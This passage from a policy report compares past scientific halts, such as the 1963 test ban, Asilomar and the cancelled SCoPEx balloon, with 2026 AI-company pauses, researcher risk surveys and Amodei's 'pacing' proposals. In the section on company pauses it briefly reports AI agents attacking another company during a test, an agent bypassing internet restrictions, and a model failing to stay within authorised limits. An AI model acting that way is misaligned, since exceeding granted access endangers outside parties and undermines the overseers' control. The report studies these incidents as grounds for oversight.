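One option is secondment, in which an outside expert works temporarily at a developer while a university or public body keeps paying their salary. In September 2026, some developers promised a related arrangement, embedded evaluators. Secondment lets experts see up close how a company makes decisions, but they may have to sign confidentiality agreements or may want a permanent job there. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors.

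A law could guarantee accredited experts access to developers' records, staff and unreleased models, so that they would have a legal right to see them without the company's permission. Subpoenas gave citizens' groups a similar power to obtain evidence in local reactor hearings. Developers can reasonably object that more access creates more chances for spies or thieves. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. Even so, their two highest levels of assurance, which require the least trust in the company, are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

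Public funding would help researchers who now depend on developers or donors. Lensen wants New Zealand to set up a national AI institute to oversee how the country uses the technology. But government money does not guarantee independence. The AEC's laboratories were government-funded, and the official who controlled their safety budget could stop research and pressure people who disagreed. A public funder therefore needs to be separate from any department that promotes AI, and employees who report dangers need legal protection.

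Standing panels can build up knowledge over many years and don't have to negotiate their creation after every crisis. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had this advantage, but its consensus rule and the Atomic Energy Commission's control over its review limited what the public learned. The International AI Safety Report has the reverse problem because it can publish its conclusions but has no right to inspect companies. An AI panel would need the power to question developers and to publish its findings, including dissenting opinions, without the developers' approval. It could still withhold details that would help someone steal or misuse a model.

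## The conditions under which halts have succeeded

Even a fully independent panel of experts can only ask for a halt. People disagree about whether past requests worked partly because they mean different things by success, which comes in three grades:

- The request was heeded: the people doing the work stopped.
- The halt lasted as long as those who asked for it intended.
- The hazard became smaller than it would have been without the halt.

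A halt can reach one grade of success and miss another. The biologists in 1974 achieved the first two, but nobody can say much about the third because the danger barely existed. The 1963 test ban fell short of what Linus Pauling had asked for, but it greatly reduced fallout. The third grade is always the hardest to judge because it requires a comparison with events that never happened.

### SCoPEx

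A cancelled Harvard experiment, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), shows how much the grades can differ. It concerned solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The usual proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Scientists worry that this could damage the ozone layer or change rainfall. If the spraying suddenly stopped, the warming it had held back would arrive very quickly.

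David Keith and Frank Keutsch designed SCoPEx to find out how such particles behave. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, a balloon would carry instruments into the stratosphere and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mainly calcium carbonate. The researchers would then compare computer simulations with the particles' actual spread. A release that small could not affect the climate. Goering (2021) reported that the first flight, planned for June 2021 near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment.

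Kiruna is in the homeland of the Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Europe. Nobody from the project had consulted them, and according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), they learned of the flight from a network that campaigns against geoengineering. In the *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups objected to both the lack of consultation and the technology, which they said could have catastrophic consequences.

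On 31 March 2021 the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which runs the launch site, called off the flight. It said scientists were divided over geoengineering, according to *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). Harvard had appointed an outside committee in 2019 to advise on the experiment. Fountain and Flavelle (2021) reported that the committee also wanted flights suspended until it could base its advice on public engagement in Sweden.

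The engagement never took place. Shaw and Stock report in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the team had suspended its work by August 2023, and that Keutsch announced in March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. He said in Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* that it was time to focus on other research. ETC Group (2024), which had opposed SCoPEx since 2015, claimed the cancellation as a victory for civil society and indigenous organisations. Opponents can fairly take credit for stopping the flight in 2021, but their claim to have ended the project three years later is weaker because the researchers never fully explained that decision.

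This was a clear success by the first two grades. The third is doubtful, because the balloon was harmless and people were worried about large-scale use of the technology, which others kept working towards. In 2022 the company Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico, and stopped working there after the government said it would ban geoengineering. A start-up called Stardust has since raised $75 million and wants governments as its customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Critics complain that the company has not been open about the materials it uses (IO+, 2026, *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles*).

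Louise Bedsworth, who chaired Harvard's committee for a time, fears that the cancellation will make researchers more secretive. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, she quotes a lead investigator as saying that next time "we won't be open in the same way". Researchers, advocates and funders discussed climate intervention at a private meeting in Iceland in November 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

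However, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) notes that Tennessee and Florida have banned deployment, though it attributes some of the American legislation to people confusing geoengineering with "chemtrails". A researcher cited in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) thinks rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the climate. If so, the move towards private companies may matter less than critics fear.

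The halt was not inevitable either. *Dimming the midnight sun?* contrasts SCoPEx with a cloud-brightening experiment near the Great Barrier Reef that went ahead. Its researchers had obtained the consent of the local indigenous organisation, and a member of that organisation took part as an observer.

### Eight candidate conditions

The Saami Council helped to stop a balloon, whereas government advisers who included two Nobel laureates could not stop the hydrogen bomb. Eight conditions might explain why some calls for restraint succeed and others fail:

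- People can name the activity narrowly.
- Those asking control the means, such as the money, sites or materials.
- The work has substitutes or little immediate value.
- Experts largely agree about the danger.
- A funder or state enforces the halt.
- No rival gains by continuing.
- Others can detect breaches.
- There is an agreed way to resume.

The ratings below are judgements, and some could reasonably be different. They were also made in hindsight, and knowing which halts held makes it tempting to find more of the conditions in those halts.

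| Case | Named narrowly | Askers control means | Cheap to give up | Experts agree | Enforced | No rival gains | Breaches visible | Way to resume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No | Collapsed within weeks |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Heeded and lasted; may have slowed Germany |
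| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| All nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Heeded, then broken |
| Tests above ground and under water, 1963 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lasted; reduced fallout |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Heeded and lasted; little hazard to reduce |
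| Transmissible H5N1, 2012–13 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Heeded, and lasted longer than planned; effect on hazard unclear |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Lasted, with exemptions; effect on hazard unclear |
| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Continuing, with one known offender |
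| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Continuing, but hardly tested |
| SCoPEx, 2021 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Heeded and lasted; effect on hazard unclear |

### Testing the conditions

A condition isn't necessary if a halt has succeeded without it, and it isn't sufficient if a halt has failed with it in place.

The recombinant DNA moratorium supports the idea that a halt needs to define the activity narrowly. Grace reports that the organisers kept their list of experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it. The American funding pause stopped projects even though its boundaries were disputed, because officials could rule on each one. Scientists who halt work voluntarily have no such official to ask, so they depend more on clear wording. But a clear definition doesn't guarantee a halt, since the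 hydrogen bomb was a clearly defined target and Truman still went ahead with it.

In 2014, it helped that the White House controlled the government money it was withholding. The Saami Council controlled neither the balloon nor the launch site, but its letter reached people who did and who had little to lose by cancelling the flight. Szilard's 1945 petition never reached Truman. The advisers of 1949 did reach him, but he had stronger reasons to refuse them.

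The two halts in nuclear testing are the best evidence that substitutes matter. The same three governments took part in both. Their moratorium covered every test and lasted less than three years, while the 1963 treaty let them keep testing underground and is still in force. The Cuban missile crisis came between the two, so it may also explain some of the difference.

The biologists of 1974 are evidence against this condition because they gave up very promising work, though only for seven months. According to Grace, Berg believes people later lost interest in banning the research because of its commercial prospects. Work may therefore be easiest to halt before anyone has built a business on it.

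Disagreement among experts helped defeat Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939, but it gave the Swedish company a reason to cancel SCoPEx. Its effect depended on whether the work could go ahead without agreement. Joliot-Curie could publish without permission, so one dissenter was enough to break the plan. The Harvard researchers needed a host for their balloon, and a host can easily refuse when experts disagree.

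The recombinant DNA moratorium held without penalties, although He Jiankui's edited babies show that a halt without strong penalties can be broken. Grace reports that companies followed the later safety guidelines more rigorously than most academic institutions did, even though the guidelines did not bind companies. Companies had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. Fear of lawsuits may also have helped. On the last night at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained who might be liable if the research hurt someone, and his alarmed listeners were readier to agree on recommendations the next day.

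Rivalry with the Soviet Union was one of the main arguments for building the hydrogen bomb. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. But the 1963 test ban lasted even though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere. It probably survived because they were too far behind to threaten the three governments that had signed. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* disputes the fear that banned research will move to places with weaker rules, arguing that this has not happened with other technologies. However, Stardust's growth after SCoPEx ended suggests that such research can sometimes move.

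The 1963 test ban exempted underground tests, which shows how much governments cared about detecting breaches. Biologists kept to their 1974 moratorium without inspections, presumably because they trusted one another more than the United States trusted the Soviet Union. That trust may have been slightly misplaced. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and the conference organiser Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while accepting that other people's might not be.

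An agreed way to resume makes a halt easier to accept. The biologists knew that a conference would take place within months, and any country can leave the test ban treaty on three months' notice. Heritable genome editing has no agreed way to resume, yet nearly everyone has held back for eleven years. SCoPEx's condition for resuming was public engagement, but Bedsworth writes that the researchers and the committee struggled over who should organise it. If nobody is responsible for meeting a condition, a postponement can become permanent.

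### AI Impacts on resisted temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is not limited to scientists' requests. It looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers collected candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier work, then picked promising ones to study.

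*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, lists three cases the organization has investigated and eleven plausible ones it has not, including nanotechnology, airships and fracking. Jeffrey Heninger did the three case studies. One is on human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

| Technology | AI Impacts' estimate of what people gave up | What held it back |
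|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups to the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power stations, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and local opposition that grew into national movements |
| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards |

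The estimates are very rough. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of the case studies, gives a more cautious figure of "many thousands" of lives that challenge trials might have saved. It concludes that social norms can restrain even very valuable technologies, especially when those norms support enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would risk its standing in medicine as well as a fine.

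Regulators also have reasons to be cautious. They take the blame when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, and they rarely suffer for refusing something useful.

Scientists seem to have the most influence when a technology is new, because officials and the public defer to what they take to be the scientific view. Scientists can also use that influence to end a halt. AI Impacts attributes the end of an informal taboo on geoengineering research to the editor of a major climate journal, and reports that the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* says the subject remained marginal for several years after a prominent 2006 paper by the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen. Both accounts can be right if there were very few papers initially.

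Opposition can also sustain itself. Critics object to geoengineering experiments because nobody has shown that the technique is safe, but without experiments researchers can't collect much of the evidence. Nuclear power had a related problem from about 1970. Countries built fewer stations, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply and safely, and high costs then discouraged further construction.

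AI Impacts mainly questions whether anyone was really tempted. Large benefits to society don't necessarily produce large profits for anyone. Pfizer, for example, might have saved many lives by selling its vaccine two months earlier without earning much more. If nobody could capture the benefits, these cases are weaker evidence that people will give up something valuable to themselves.

The summary also calls public support for the present nuclear safety regime gravely mistaken. Whether or not that is right, a halt can last as long as its supporters want and still do more harm than good, for instance by keeping coal plants open or delaying a vaccine.

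### Maas on technological restraint

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has searched more widely. He describes a long, unfinished list of candidate cases, with his subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was. His Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) covers technologies that people delayed as well as ones they deliberately abandoned.

The causes of past halts vary widely. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's planned bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. By Maas's count, states carried out or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

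Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect if states simply pursued their interests, and often better than people expected at the time. He thinks restraint is easier when a technology takes a long time to build, has an uncertain payoff and offers no profitable uses along the way. It also helps if a single institution controls the work or the public dislikes it.

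Maas's list is good evidence that technologies are not inevitable, but weaker evidence about the effect of calls for restraint. Investors who misunderstood the law, for example, were not responding to a warning. Maas also attributes the early decline of electric cars to their less masculine image, but their short battery range was at least as good a reason to prefer petrol.

### Why the evidence is weak

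Eight conditions that can each be present or absent make 256 possible combinations, and the table has only 11 cases, so even careful ratings can't separate the conditions' effects. The cases also aren't independent. Berg and Baltimore helped to organise more than one of the biologists' efforts, and the same two superpowers dominate the nuclear weapons cases.

The choice of cases is also a problem. Historians and campaigners remember Asilomar because it worked, and AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had resisted. A study that begins with successes cannot show how often the same conditions were present when a request failed, and it can reveal little about requests that scientists made privately and others ignored.

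Maas points to an error in the other direction. New weapons and failed treaties are memorable, while a plan that someone quietly dropped may leave little or no record. People may also later assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, and so not count its abandonment as restraint. Nobody knows whether more cases of restraint or more failed attempts at it have been forgotten, so the known cases could make halts look either easier or harder than they are.

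Governments have also dropped weapons programmes for their own reasons, such as cost, infighting or pressure from allies, and Kennedy's reasons for the test ban went beyond fallout. When a government already wants to stop, scientists may help by giving it a good justification or a way to check that others comply. That does not show they could have persuaded an unwilling government.

### Which conditions look necessary

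The only requirement that seems close to certain is that somebody with control over the people, money, sites or materials must agree to stop. This is true almost by definition. Those asking for the halt do not need that control, but they need a way to reach and persuade whoever has it.

A voluntary halt probably needs a narrow description of the work to be stopped, since people can't reliably comply with a request they don't understand. Enforcement looks necessary for a halt to last many years once the work has become valuable, though the evidence is only moderate. Informal compliance held for seven months in 1974 and a year in 2012. The halt to heritable genome editing has lasted much longer, but many countries back it with laws and the procedure still has little immediate value.

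Cheap substitutes help at every stage and may matter most when a state must give something up. Detecting breaches and preventing rivals from gaining seem to matter mainly when the parties distrust one another. Confidence in both should be low, because nearly all the evidence comes from the Cold War. It also helps when experts agree and when there is an agreed way to resume the work, but halts have held without either.

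These conclusions are about whether people stop and for how long. The cases provide much less evidence about whether stopping makes the world safer. The 1963 treaty is the only case in the table with a clear, measurable reduction in a hazard, which was fallout rather than nuclear war.

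## How the AI field has reacted to risk, compared with physics and biology

In past halts, somebody with control over the work had to agree to stop. In AI, the heads of a few frontier developers have that control, and by the end of 2026 two of them were publicly asking for limits on their own industry. Whether the field has reacted well depends on the evidence one looks at, because researchers' beliefs about the danger, their public requests and their companies' actions often don't match.

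### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has run the longest series of surveys, with four rounds since 2016 that questioned people who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the newest round, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, long before the incidents that led AI companies to pause some of their work.

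According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the project emailed 19,874 people who had published at six venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the organisers removed those from people they had invited by mistake.

In one question, the organisers asked respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, and a minority who gave very high figures raised the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. These answers are guesses about something that has never happened.

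The median was only 5 per cent in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. But people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 per cent. The mean rose much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that it was 16.2 per cent in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by a different team, surveyed 296 researchers in 2019 and found a median of 2 per cent for an extremely bad outcome, though it worded the question differently.

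Researchers also expect powerful AI sooner than they used to. In 2016 they thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the 2024 round, the date was 2042. But when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. The two questions sound similar, so the 56-year gap is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single figure.

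Nine in ten people did not reply, and the worried may have been more likely to answer. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked the 2023 round and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but such a check can only compare traits that the researchers know for everyone they invited, so it can't show whether those who didn't reply were less worried. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few people from frontier developers, which now publish less at these venues.

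Self-selection can have a large effect. People who came to a public event on AI and extinction at Harvard gave a median of 50 per cent on a similar question before it began. Insiders who speak to the press are also unusual. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of frontier developers, and SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports some of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented, so the interviews can't establish how common such views are inside the companies.

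Estimates vary widely among well-known experts too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. The paper reports that many AI experts know little about the basic concepts of AI safety research. That may explain some of the disagreement, but LeCun and Yampolskiy both know the arguments well.

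Researchers can also think a disaster possible without making it a priority. In another study, which Portfolio cites, only 3 per cent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly set goals.

The respondents also disagreed about slowing down. Asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. A much larger share, 72 per cent, wanted more safety research.

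Opinion may have shifted since then. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 per cent wanted the most advanced AI slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what appears to be the same survey and says more than half favoured slowing or stopping. But 103 people are too few to establish a trend, especially as the survey used different questions.

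In 1939, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent. The median AI researcher gives the same figure for something much worse. Physicists could find out whether a chain reaction was possible by counting neutrons, but nobody has an experiment that would settle the question about AI.

### What they have asked for

The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 agreed on 23 principles. Under these principles, developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict controls. Unlike the biologists, the researchers did not name experiments that should wait.

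| Date | Statement | Request | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Asilomar AI principles | Cooperate on safety and strictly control self-improving systems | Conditions on the work |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Halt to development |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | None |
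| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Halt to development |
| September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Slow the improvement of AI models and coordinate the pace | Delay, with some outside control |
| November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Pass laws that include a waiting period between models | Delay and outside control |

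The 2023 pause letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not adopt one. No frontier developer stopped. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, which ranks the danger "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Signing it did not require them to change anything they did. The superintelligence statement called for much more, a halt with no end date.

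In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for something between these positions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that companies should continue in the same direction but improve their models more slowly, so that safety work has time to keep up. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and links the phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July. The atomic physicists rarely asked for this kind of restraint.

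Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying the dangers of those models, he writes, was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test. He wants outside evaluators inside every developer, shared limits for companies in democracies, and eventually an agreement that includes authoritarian states. More than 20 researchers made a related case that month, with a forecast that supports restraint but is not a proposal for it. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* (2026), their tentative extrapolations suggest that by the middle of 2028 AI will automate research projects that take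 months.

Amodei's argument explains why a pause is more useful now, but it is unfair to the 2023 signatories. They wanted companies to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for advanced AI, which did not require a dangerous model.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes five elements for American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a slower pace overall. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that safe development is possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely,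 or how he would find out if he were wrong.

The speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which collects hostile reactions to the essay, reports that Amodei compares this to a control rod in a reactor. The comparison is slightly inaccurate because control rods make each fission cause fewer new ones, while a waiting period leaves each model just as able to improve the next and only lengthens the time between generations. In a reactor, some neutrons lengthen that time by emerging seconds late, and operators could not control the reaction without this delay.

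Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically, that self-improvement would need six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the legal proposal, would add up to between 12 and 18 months. In his September essay, Amodei says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, the legal proposal might be enough, but Anthropic's own wait is far too short.

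A few hours after the second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These limits would restrict what developers build rather than how fast they build it.

### What the companies stopped

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it withdrew the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The obvious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will overtake it. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb made much the same argument in 1949,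 when they warned that Stalin would get ahead if the United States held back.

Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work, although no public pledge required them to. The table lists the main cases. Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward, and pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

| When (2026) | Company | What stopped | For how long | What ended it, or would end it |
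|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | OpenAI resumed it |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI started it |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Anthropic's decision |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | No fixed length | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
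| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment |
| From November | Anthropic | General release of some new frontier models | No fixed length | Better detection of misuse |
| From November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days per model | The period runs out |

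OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

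These halts did set work back, but most affected only one stage while others continued. UA.News reports that Anthropic carried on with smaller research projects during the pretraining delay, which will make up for part of the lost time. The company also used the delay to move dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security, and was moving more than a hundred other employees.

In every case the company chose when to stop and set the conditions for resuming. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could grow over time, which would also be up to Anthropic. The flu researchers of 2012 also decided when to start and end their pause, but they said publicly which experiments had stopped, and other laboratories could recognise those experiments if somebody published them.

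Outsiders can't yet verify that a company has halted a training run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it begins. The delay was not new either, since Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Statements made under securities law may therefore be better evidence of a halt than anything the AI field has set up to verify one.

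Individuals have also refused to take part. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused both companies of racing to build systems they could not fully control, according to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Unlike Rotblat in 1944, Coxon gave his reasons publicly, and others soon backed him. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Amodei published his first essay within days of Coxon's resignation, though he doesn't cite the resignation as a reason.

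Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, and Nanda has stayed at Google DeepMind. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. This is a respectable reason, but it is hard to disprove, and a researcher could give it at almost any level of danger.

### Why others oppose slowing down

Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. LeCun argues that large language models, which power today's chatbots and agents, cannot lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a slowdown would delay useful products to prevent something they cannot do. In the Cybernews survey, 52 per cent of researchers thought human-level AI would require a fundamental breakthrough. This argument is a serious objection to forecasts of extinction, but a weaker answer to Amodei's worry about agents that break into computers, because existing models have already done that.

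Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back one of its own models. One advantage of his approach is that each company can act on its own test results without waiting for rivals to agree. But it works only if every developer is careful, and each company is judging its own product under commercial pressure.

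Supporters of open weights instead object that strict rules for frontier models could make it illegal or too expensive for developers to publish their models' weights. They want the weights published so that outsiders can study the models and a few companies don't control the technology. Their concern about concentrated power is reasonable, but nobody could halt the use of a dangerous model once its weights were public.

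The US government has refused to slow development because it sees AI as a race with China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call with the words "whoever wins AI wins". China's state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, much as the Soviet Union had viewed the Baruch Plan. Amodei answers that the United States can restrict China's access to advanced chips and so have time to be careful. According to Freedom Bunker, he estimates that American companies are at most six to twelve months ahead. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each generation could use up that lead after a few models unless China slowed down too.

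Other critics doubt the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive regulations would protect Anthropic and other large companies from smaller competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race for market share is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning set the pace. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries instead about the officials who would enforce a speed limit, since nobody has explained how to keep them honest.

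Some also suspect that the warnings are publicity. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026, after raising $81.3 billion, and Amodei published his second essay eleven days later. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, although index funds also had to buy them that day. The company had released its commercial products on schedule.

The delay is better evidence of sincerity than the essays, because Anthropic could lose something by it. The company warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June. But the cartel argument could hold even if Anthropic is sincere, because a rule can protect both the public and large companies. Legislators would therefore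 have to look at what compliance costs a small developer. One remedy would be to apply the waiting period only to models above a high level of capability, which small companies rarely build.

Some critics think the companies are asking for far too little. Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the sensible thing to do is stop the car. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, because each could stop on its own.

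### The five questions asked of AI

In AI, as in nuclear physics and molecular biology, people inside the field recognised the hazard. The first to speak were mostly academics and campaigners with little control over frontier models. By 2026 the heads of AI companies and some of their staff were giving similar warnings. Requests from these groups have included a six-month moratorium, an indefinite prohibition, and a wait of 60 to 90 days between models.

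AI companies have stopped far less work than people have asked for. Two companies interrupted parts of their own work, and Meta delayed a release, but no halt has covered the whole industry. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next one. The institutions created since then are also mostly voluntary, including embedded evaluators and an accord that American companies signed at the White House in September. The biologists had binding rules for government-funded research within two years of their letter, but more than three years after the AI pause letter, the United States has no federal law that limits the training of frontier models.

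### AI and the eight conditions

These ratings use the same conditions as the earlier cases and are just as open to dispute.

| Case | Named narrowly | Askers control means | Cheap to give up | Experts agree | Enforced | No rival gains | Breaches visible | Way to resume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Ignored |
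| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No halt |
| Company pauses, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Carried out, but short; effect on hazard unclear |

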